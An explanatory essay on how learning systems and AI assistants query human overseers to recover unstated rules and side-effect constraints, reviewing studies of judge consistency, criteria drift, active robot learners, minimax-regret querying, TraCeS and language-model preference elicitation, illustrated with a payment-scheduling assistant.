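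One remedy, which Dasgupta also preferred, is to choose from real cases. Freund, Seung and colleagues noted that most early work let the learner construct its own questions, and they doubted how widely the good results applied, since each was specific to one class of rules. They studied *query by committee*, in which the learner looks at naturally occurring cases and asks about those on which several candidate rules that fit the answers so far disagree. For the digits, it would ask about a real handwritten scrawl. This removes the meaningless blurs but not the borderline cases. The method may even favor them, because the scrawls on which the candidates disagree are likely to be the ones people find ambiguous.

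Another remedy is to build cases only from parts that always make sense together. A judge can understand a schedule with payroll in week 1 and rent in week 2, whatever the learner's reason for asking about it. Odd schedules take effort to check, but judges can still read them, which is probably why researchers in constraint acquisition have worried less about unreadable questions than researchers working with images.

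### How consistent judges are

To correct for wrong answers, a learner needs to know how often people give them. The usual approach is to have people judge the same cases twice. In *Reliability of actual and predicted judgments across time*, 33 students rated how acceptable it would be to build each of 50 hypothetical utility plants and described their strategy, then repeated both tasks two weeks later. On average, the two sets of ratings agreed better than chance, as did the predictions from the students' own descriptions and from a statistical model of their judgments. Better-than-chance agreement is a low standard when the learner permanently discards candidates based on an overseer's answers.

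There is no general error rate to use instead. Ashton (2000) reviewed studies of repeated judgements and found them concentrated in medicine and psychology, weather forecasting, personnel decisions and business. Average reliability varied between these fields and depended on whether people repeated their judgements in the same session or later. Ashton called knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

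How well a formula fits someone's judgements roughly indicates how inconsistent those judgements could be. *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* had Irish GPs assess descriptions of patients with chronic back pain. A weighted sum of details such as mobility and current pain accounted for 78% of the variation in a typical doctor's ratings of severity and 71% of the variation in their ratings of future disability risk. The remaining variation could come from inconsistency or from a consistent rule that no weighted sum can express. The formula's fit also varied more between doctors for future risk than for severity.

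Kahneman and Klein conclude in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the quality of a person's judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the person has had to learn from it. A timetabler hears about every clash within days, but a manager who approves payments may never learn that one was a mistake, so her confidence in her verdicts is less informative to the learner.

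Repeating questions also misses errors that a judge makes the same way each time, which theory treats as the most harmful. Suppose the manager judges 50 payments twice and changes her answer on nine of them, or 18%. If each answer is independently wrong with probability p, two answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so p is about 10%. But she may have misjudged five other payments the same way both times, and those would look like her most reliable answers, so a repeat test gives only a minimum for the error rate.

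The stocking study shows how errors can persist, because the same layout would probably produce the same mistake next time. Nisbett and Wilson list other influences that people rarely notice, including the order of the cases and the contrast between one case and the next. A level 9 payment may look modest just after a level 13 payment and large just after a level 5. The manager sees different payments before level 9 under halving than under climbing, so she might answer differently even if she is trying to follow one rule. Repeating a question unchanged would not reveal these errors, but changing the order or layout would reveal some of them.

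People judging AI outputs show similar problems. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built a tool that turns a person's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades into automatic checks. Nine professionals who work with language models tried it on a system that extracts the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. One of them twice graded an output as bad while believing it was fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Someone who does this would seem reliable if asked to grade the same examples again, even while repeating an early mistake.

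Errors cluster where a property is hard to perceive, as well as where it is close to a threshold. Five of the nine said that an automatic check would be better than they were at judging some criteria, such as whether a text exceeds a word limit. Someone who glances at a 150-word answer may approve it under a 100-word limit, even though it is far over.

The professionals also meant different things by the same request. All of them wanted outputs without hashtags, but for a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the system to leave Nike out entirely, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. If a learner combined their grades, an output listing "Nike" would be labeled both acceptable and unacceptable. Correcting for grading errors would not resolve the conflict, because neither person had made a mistake and they had no shared rule to recover.

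### When judging changes the rule

Shankar and colleagues also found what they call *criteria drift*, in which people change their standards as they grade. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, but they could not do so without restarting the tool's process. The same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how often such entities appeared, they required only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Several participants changed earlier grades.

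The study was small, and its participants were programmers who worked for about an hour, most of them on a task the researchers had supplied. People with years of experience in their own job may drift less. The study also doesn't establish whether participants were forming new standards or noticing ones they had always held. If they had always held them, the earlier grades were mistakes and the learner should replace them, but if the standards were new, the earlier grades were correct when the participants gave them.

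A version space cannot handle either case, because it assumes that all the answers describe one fixed rule. Take outputs that each list ten entities, and candidates of the form "at most j of the ten may fail to be proper nouns", with j from 0 to 10. The overseer starts out requiring all ten to be proper nouns, so for her j is 0. The learner uses halving:

| Entities that are not proper nouns | Her standard at the time | Answer | Values of j left |
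|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none allowed | unacceptable | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | none allowed | unacceptable | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | up to 4 allowed | acceptable | 1 |

The overseer relaxed her standard before the last question. Each answer was correct when she gave it, and the version space converged with no sign of a problem. But the learned rule allows exactly one such entity, and she never held that rule during the dialogue.

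If the overseer starts to care about something new, such as hashtags, and the bias contains no constraint about it, the learner will attribute her new refusals to entity counts or anything else in the bias that happens to fit.

A learner can limit the harm by storing every case and its answer, so that it can rebuild the version space when she revises an answer. It can also show her some early cases again at the end. If she now accepts the output with two entities that are not proper nouns, which she rejected earlier, the learner can ask her which answer she wants to keep. Shankar and colleagues recommend letting people revise their criteria and the automatic checks together. One of their participants thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples before setting any criteria.

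Drift also makes the choice of questions more important, because the cases a learner shows may affect the standard an overseer forms. In candidate elimination, by contrast, the order of the cases doesn't affect which rules remain. A halving learner shows a mixture far worse than ordinary work, with about half the cases unacceptable on the payment chain. An overseer who has seen many terrible outputs may become more forgiving of a merely poor one, or stricter because she has learned what to look for. Shankar and colleagues did not test which cases make people more forgiving and which make them stricter.

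### Being questioned

Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, tested a learner very similar to the one in this method with human teachers. Their robot, Simon, learned concepts such as "house", defined as a pink triangle on top of a square of any colour. Simon kept a version space and chose questions that divided it as evenly as possible. For each question, it asked the teacher to swap one of the paper shapes and say whether the result was still a house. To tolerate mistaken answers, it kept the candidates that matched the most answers, even if none matched all of them.

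Each of 24 people taught Simon in four ways. In one, Simon never asked anything, and the teacher chose all the examples. In the other three, Simon asked a question after every example, asked only when the teacher's examples had become uninformative, or waited for the teacher to ask whether it had any questions.

Without questions, only six of the 24 people taught the concept exactly. The others left gaps in their examples, and on average people overestimated how much Simon had learned. Simon learned significantly more, and more quickly, in all three versions with questions. But everyone began with the version without questions, and each version used a different concept, so practice and easier concepts may explain part of the improvement.

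In *Timid acquisition of constraint satisfaction problems* (2005), O'Connell, O'Sullivan and Freuder tried to address the teachers' difficulty in choosing examples. In their system, the user supplies only acceptable examples. They compared ways of choosing these, identified the best, and built an assistant to help users who would not choose so well unaided. They report that it significantly helps "a human user" describe a target network with very few examples. However, their summary mentions no human participants, and researchers usually use simulated users to compare fixed strategies. The result is therefore probably better evidence for the value of good examples than for how well people work with an assistant.

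The scheduling problem shows how much the choice of examples can matter. Payroll (payment 1) and rent (payment 4) must go out in different weeks, and six ≠ constraints, one for each pair of payments, are still undecided. A manager asked for an acceptable schedule might well offer 1, 2, 3, 4, which puts each payment in its own week and so rules out none of the constraints. The schedules 1, 1, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 2, 2 are also acceptable, and together they rule out all five false constraints, but few people would think to offer a schedule with three payments in one week.

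People generally liked Simon's questions. They rated Simon more intelligent and more enjoyable to teach when it asked them. One person found the version with constant questions "really easy because I didn't have to think". That would be worrying in an overseer, whose answers are useful only if she thinks about them. Others disliked being bombarded or felt that they had become peripheral. When asked to choose between the two less insistent versions, two-thirds of people preferred the one in which Simon waited for an invitation.

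Teachers could ignore Simon's questions, and some did. The researchers expected people to answer more readily when Simon asked less often, but people answered a larger share of its questions when it asked constantly. The likely reason is that Simon could swap only one shape at a time, so it sometimes had to ask a useless question on the way to a useful one. This happened more in the versions with fewer questions, and people often noticed that Simon already knew the answer. An overseer may therefore skip a question because she thinks it is pointless rather than because she is unsure. A learner would misread her if it treated the skipped question as doubt about a constraint, as one of the methods tested on simulated overseers does.

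These dialogues were short. Once the teacher has shown Simon one correct house, each of the six features (the colour, shape and size of both pieces) either matters or doesn't, which leaves 64 possibilities that about six good questions can narrow to one. Participants in the other studies also judged few cases. Wang and colleagues had each person label 100 comments. Some of the professionals in Shankar and colleagues' study graded for up to ten minutes, while others stopped after ten outputs, and the grading screen had a button marked "I'm Tired". Learning jigsaw Sudoku took thousands of questions even with guidance, far more than any of these people answered. Their patience with Simon is therefore weak evidence of how carefully someone would answer the thousandth question, or whether they would continue that long.

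People may also prefer to be asked whether a particular feature matters. In a later study by Cakmak and Thomaz, reported by Georgia Tech, a robot asked several types of question, and 72% of participants called these feature questions the smartest. The answer to "does the size matter?" can halve the candidates, as a good membership query can, but it requires the person to state part of her rule. Judging by the results for stated weights, people can often do that. The manager could probably say that the hour of a payment doesn't matter to her, and the learner could then use its membership queries to find the limit.

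## AI systems that ask people about unstated constraints

The learners described so far try to recover the overseer's whole rule. An assistant with a specific task often needs to learn less, because it only has to find one good way of doing the task that the overseer would accept. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes such an agent, which plans the task, checks what else each plan would change, and asks the user about the changes that matter before it acts.

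### Side effects the overseer may mind

The agent describes its surroundings as a list of features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open. It knows it may change some of them (*free* features) and must leave others alone (*locked* features). The user has said nothing about the rest, which are *unknown*. The agent treats every unknown feature as locked until she says otherwise. In effect, it acts on the strictest surviving candidate. It therefore never causes a side effect she would object to, if her answers are right and the list includes everything she cares about.

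In Zhang and colleagues' example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. Slower routes require opening a door, and some also require moving a box that may contain something fragile.

Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious, so the robot first works out which ones could affect its plans. It finds the best plan if all the unknown features were free, and lists the features that plan changes. It then locks those features in different combinations, finds the best plan for each combination, and adds any new features these plans change to the list. The list is complete when no new features turn up. In the example, it contains the carpet, two boxes and one door. The robot doesn't need to ask about the room's other box and other door, because no best plan would change them whatever the user said.

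The number of combinations can double with each feature on the list, so this is slow for long lists. The robot can often skip combinations whose best plan it already knows, and in the example it skips 11 of 16.

### One chance to ask

The payment assistant can face the same kind of choice. Suppose a supplier offers 10% off whatever part of a £1,000 invoice the firm pays today, but the current account has nothing to spare. If the assistant waits, it changes nothing and saves nothing. It has three ways to find the money:

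- It could draw £800 from the reserve account, which saves £80.
- It could postpone a £200 payment to another supplier, which saves £20, or £100 together with the reserve.
- It could pay the whole invoice from the overdraft, which saves £90 after a £10 fee.

The manager has never said whether the assistant may do any of these. Postponing next week's payroll would not free any money today, so the assistant does not need to ask about it.

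Suppose she has time to answer about only two of the three. For each pair, the assistant looks for the situation in which it would lose the most by not having asked about a different pair. That loss is the *regret*, and the *minimax-regret* query is the one whose largest regret is smallest:

| Asks about | Worst case | Saving | Saving with the best pair | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve and other supplier | she allows only the overdraft | £0 | £90 | £90 |
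| Other supplier and overdraft | she allows everything except the overdraft | £20 | £100 | £80 |
| Reserve and overdraft | she allows everything except the overdraft | £80 | £100 | £20 |

The assistant should ask about the reserve and the overdraft. A greedy method would ask about the worst pair in the table, the reserve and the other supplier, because it starts from the most profitable plan and asks about the two features that plan changes. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example of a greedy method choosing badly.

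They tested their algorithm on 1,500 randomly generated grids, each with ten carpets that the user might or might not want kept clean. The algorithm always found a minimax-regret query, and it took less time than checking every possible query. The greedy method did about as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. It fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four and all ten were relevant. The tests involved no people, because regret is calculated over possible answers.

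An agent that takes shortcuts in choosing its question may ask a less useful one, but the shortcuts can't make the agent unsafe, because its final plan still changes only what the user has approved.

### Asking until there is a safe plan

Sometimes the agent has no acceptable plan to fall back on. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) let the agent ask one question at a time until it has a safe plan or can tell that none exists.

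Suppose the firm must now pay the invoice in full today and has no overdraft. The assistant needs £800 from the reserve, and it can get the other £200 by postponing a payment to either supplier A or supplier B. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the manager will allow it to use the reserve and a 60% chance that they will allow each postponement.

The assistant asks fewer questions on average if it starts with the reserve, because both plans need it and a refusal ends the search at once. If she allows the reserve, the assistant asks about supplier A and, 40% of the time, has to go on to supplier B, so the average is 1 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.7 questions. Another natural approach is to take the plan most likely to be acceptable and ask first about the part she is most likely to approve, which is one of the suppliers. This takes 2.24 questions on average. Finding out her view on all three features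 would always take three.

The best order for the questions depends on the probabilities. If there is a 90% chance that she will allow the reserve but only a 10% chance for each postponement, there is probably no safe plan, and the assistant can establish that most quickly by getting a refusal for both suppliers. Starting with the suppliers takes 2.09 questions on average, compared with 2.71 if the assistant starts with the reserve.

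The dialogue can therefore end with the assistant either finding a safe plan or learning that none exists. It has a safe plan once she has approved the reserve and at least one postponement, and it knows that no plan is safe once she has refused the reserve or both postponements. It can't tell in advance which will happen, so Zhang and colleagues score each question by its expected progress towards both outcomes. Their simpler score gives the right first question in the first version of the example but not in the second. A slower score, which also uses an estimate of the probability that a safe plan exists, gives the right first question in both.

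In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, a system using either score needed almost as few questions as one using the best possible strategy. Finding that strategy took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, and the scores were much quicker to compute.

The assistant uses these questions to request a general permission. "May I draw on the reserve?" is hard to answer because the manager might allow £800 but not £8,000, or allow it only if the assistant tops up the account by Friday. The 2018 paper discusses features that the agent may change as long as it changes them back, but the agent has to ask more with each added condition. The assistant could instead show the manager the complete plan, as in a membership query. She could judge that more easily, but if she refused, the assistant wouldn't know which part she objected to.

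### Learning a limit from labelled behaviour

Zhang and colleagues assume that somebody has already listed the features, which can be hard for continuous behaviour such as driving. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane, which may be fine at low speed to avoid a pothole but unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. Someone who watched the drive could probably judge it without a formula.

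TraCeS is a method for *constrained reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a separate cost below a limit. Usually a designer specifies both the cost and the limit. An earlier method, in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), learns the cost from feedback but must be given the limit. TraCeS is given neither, and learns only from verdicts on whether the agent's behaviour has stayed acceptable so far.

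A verdict on a whole run doesn't show which moment was to blame, so TraCeS has to work that out:

1. A neural network reads the run step by step and gives each step a factor between 0 and 1.
2. It multiplies the factors to estimate the probability that the run is still acceptable. Factors of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.30 give about 29%, and most of the blame falls on the third step.
3. Training adjusts the factors until the products match the verdicts.
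4. The agent treats the negative logarithm of each factor as the cost of that step, and learns to keep the average total below −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. If the estimates are right, at least 90% of its runs will then be acceptable.
5. The method asks for verdicts on the new runs whose estimated cost is most uncertain relative to its size, and repeats the process.

The multiplication relies on the assumption that a violation can't be undone. That assumption suits a fall or a collision better than a late payment, which an overseer might forgive once the supplier is paid.

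Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot run without going too fast. The verdicts in these tests came from a program that knew the true cost and its limit of 25. For comparison, the researchers built a simpler learner that also had to estimate both the cost and the limit:

| Method | Labelled runs per task | Tasks with average cost within the limit |
|---|---|---|
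| TraCeS | 2,627 to 8,832 | 12 of 12 |
| Simpler learner | 6,000 or 12,000 | 5 of 12 |
| TraCeS, limited to 1,000 runs | 1,000 | 12 of 12 |
| TraCeS, 1,000 runs chosen at random | 1,000 | 10 of 12 |
| Simpler learner, limited to 1,000 runs | 1,000 | 2 of 12 |

Most of the improvement over the simpler learner seems to come from how TraCeS assigns blame. Choosing which runs to label made the difference between meeting and missing the limit on only two tasks.

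Some failures also don't show up in the averages. On one task with 1,000 labelled runs, the average cost over eight repetitions was 22.1, with a standard deviation of 17.7. Costs can't be negative, so with a spread that wide, at least one of the eight trained agents must have gone over the limit.

The label counts understate the work for a human judge. They leave out the runs used to train the network before the agent started learning, although TraCeS also met the limit without this pretraining on the four tasks where the researchers tried it. Each labelled run also needed a verdict every 5 or 20 steps, and a run of 1,000 steps judged every 20 steps needs 50 verdicts. A person could instead mark only the first checkpoint at which the run had become unacceptable, but would still have to watch at least 1,000 runs.

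In one small experiment, a person gave the verdicts, judging whether a simulated cheetah fell over within 150 steps. With 100 labelled runs in each of three repetitions, TraCeS kept the cheetah upright more often than the two other methods. The result is encouraging about how many labels the method needs, but anyone could have stated the rule "don't fall over", so the experiment doesn't test whether the method can recover a rule its judge can't put into words.

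TraCeS also has to let the agent misbehave to learn what counts as misbehaviour, which is harmless in a simulator. For real tasks, *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2020) proposes asking the user about hypothetical behaviour, so that the user can identify unsafe states before the agent reaches them. The agent needs a reasonably accurate model of how its environment responds to ask good questions.

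### Questions written by a language model

Every method so far depends on a designer who decides in advance which features, constraints or measurements the learner can use. A language model can write questions about almost anything. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, compared three kinds of question that GPT-4 could ask:

- It could make up a case and ask for a verdict, such as whether a system should accept a particular unusual email address. This is a membership query.
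- It could ask a general yes-or-no question, such as whether to allow email addresses with subdomains.
- It could ask an open question, such as what special characters an address may contain.

The 388 participants each used one method for up to five minutes. The tasks were to convey which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings look like valid email addresses. Some participants wrote their own instructions instead of answering questions, and two further groups labelled existing examples for the article task. Participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted each person's verdicts from what that person had written.

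The general yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than self-written instructions in all three tasks, although the bread study was too small to rule out chance. GPT-4's questions also did better than instructions in most of the other comparisons. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing instructions, and often less so.

Judging made-up cases worked best in the email task, which had the most technical rule. It was the only method there that helped GPT-4 predict people's verdicts significantly better than it did with no information about the person. Written instructions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse. That may have been chance, but some participants had plainly misdescribed their own standards. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". This is direct evidence of a gap between stating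 a rule and recognising what it should allow. The success of the general questions is evidence that people can often state part of a rule when asked about the right part.

The result does not necessarily conflict with Wang and colleagues' study of YouTube filters, in which written descriptions worked better than labelled examples, because here GPT-4 could choose unusual cases and participants could explain their answers. One person would accept stealing bread from a large company to feed a family, but added that stealing to get back at the company would be a problem. A learner that recorded only "acceptable" would have missed that qualification.

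Li and colleagues also checked whether the questions had changed people's standards. Participants who had talked to GPT-4 judged the new cases much as participants who had written instructions did, so there was no sign that the questions had biased them in a particular direction. The five-minute sessions may have been too short to produce the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed.

The study measured how well GPT-4 predicted verdicts on average, mostly on cases that the researchers had written or collected. It doesn't show whether the mistakes were mainly false permissions or false prohibitions, which matters a lot for an assistant that acts on its predictions. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and a newer one might ask better questions.

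*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) surveys other methods, which prompt or train a language model to ask for clarification, for example when a request is ambiguous. Asking about ambiguity isn't enough to catch unstated constraints. "Pay this invoice today" is clear, and an assistant that asked only about unclear wording would empty the reserve account without checking first. Zhang and colleagues' agent would ask, because it decides whether to ask based on what its plan would change, however clear the instruction is.

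### Weighing rules that a model proposes

GPT-4 had no explicit list of candidate rules in Li and colleagues' study. The researchers simply told it to ask whatever would be most informative, and suggested that later work could measure uncertainty explicitly. One way to do that comes from *Bayesian experimental design*, a statistical method for choosing experiments, which *BED-LLM* (2025) applies to language models that gather information. The learner gives each candidate a weight and asks the question with the greatest *expected information gain*. As *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) explains, information gain is the reduction in entropy from before the answer to after it:

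expected gain = H(weights now) − average of H(weights after the answer), where H = −Σ w log2 w.

Suppose a model has generated three explanations for the manager's refusals. She might object to large payments (weight 0.5), to unapproved suppliers (0.25) or to payments outside office hours (0.25). A large payment to an approved supplier during office hours has an expected gain of 1 bit, because the explanation that predicts a refusal has half the weight. A small payment to an unapproved supplier during office hours has an expected gain of 0.81 bits. When yes-or-no answers are reliable, the formula favors even splits, as halving does, but it also works when the answers are noisy.

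With open-ended questions, the learner can't calculate the gain for every question it might ask. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a language model plays 20 Questions to guess an animal. It writes up to 15 yes-or-no questions that should split the current list of possible animals about evenly, and the program chooses between them by estimating the expected gain of each. Once only one or two animals are left, the model asks directly whether the animal is one of them.

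Asking questions works in 20 Questions because the other player knows the animal. But a manager can't reliably answer questions about a rule she has never stated, so a model would have to write cases for her to judge instead.

Calculating information gain during a dialogue is also slow. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* describes training a language model on the questions chosen by a program that does the calculation, so that the model can ask similar questions without calculating. When the researchers left one task out of the training, the skill didn't carry over to that task. They contrast this with work by Qiu and colleagues, who trained models to imitate a Bayesian program's predictions and found that this transferred to new kinds of recommendation and shopping tasks. Skill at choosing questions may generalise less well than skill at using the answers, so a model trained to ask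 about payments might not get much better at asking about letters.

### When the right rule isn't on the list

When the candidates are sentences that a model has written, the learner loses several guarantees that a fixed bias gave it.

An AI system has no complete list of the rules an overseer could have, so N, the number of candidates in the log2 N bound, is unknown. A question that splits the system's proposed rules evenly may split the rules the overseer could actually have very unevenly.

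Convergence also becomes impossible to prove. The learner may have only one sentence left because the model hasn't generated another. It can also be hard to tell whether two sentences mean the same thing. "No unusual payments to new suppliers" and "no large payments to unfamiliar payees" might agree on nearly every case or on very few. A model has to interpret both sentences case by case, and it can misjudge cases as other trained judges do.

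The most serious problem with leaving the manager's actual rule out of the candidate rules is that the assistant can no longer rely on them to act safely before the dialogue ends. If the candidates include that rule and the manager answers correctly, the assistant can safely do anything that all the remaining candidates allow. Without it, they may all allow a payment that the manager would refuse.

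A learner can't tell from the weights alone that the real rule is missing, because the weights always add up to 1. Suppose the manager's real rule is to refuse payments to anyone whose bank details changed in the past week, but the model has proposed only the three rules about size, suppliers and hours, which now start with equal weights. After ten answers, the size rule disagrees with four and the other two rules disagree with six each. If the learner assumes that 10% of answers are wrong, each extra disagreement divides a rule's weight by nine, so the size rule ends up with 98% of the total. A learner that stopped at 95% would adopt this rule, even though it is wrong in about four cases out of ten.

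The learner can detect the problem by checking how well its best rule fits. If that rule were right, the probability of four or more wrong answers out of ten would be only about 1.3%, so the learner has good reason to ask the model for new rules and score them against the stored answers. Suppose the model then suggests the rule about bank details, which disagrees with one answer. Even if this rule starts with a hundredth of the weight of each of the others, it ends up with 88% of the total. Candidate elimination can't recover this way, because it can't add a rule that was never in the bias.

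This recovery has three requirements. The model has to think of the right rule, or something close to it. The learner has to test the new rule on new cases, because a rule suggested after the fact may fit by coincidence. A rule no better than a coin toss would match at least nine of the ten answers about 1% of the time, so a model that suggested a hundred such rules would probably produce one that looked as good as the right one. The learner also has to guard against rules that fit only by listing exceptions, because a model can always write one that matches every answer so far.

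The third requirement is a case that exposes the gap. A learner that chooses its own questions may never show one. If all its rules are about payment size, it will vary only the size, and the check on the best rule will find nothing wrong. Cases drawn from the firm's ordinary payments would eventually include one with new bank details. An open question such as "is there anyone you would hesitate to pay?" might bring up the bank details sooner.

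The calculation shows recovery is possible in principle, and Li and colleagues' study offers some indirect evidence that it can happen with people. Participants reported that GPT-4's questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of, and the ".edu" address contradicted a rule that its author had written down as complete. But the researchers didn't remove a known rule from a list of candidates and measure how often the dialogue found it again. 20 Questions is an easier test than that would be, because a language model can name most animals, and a player who hears "no" to the last one on the list knows the list was wrong.
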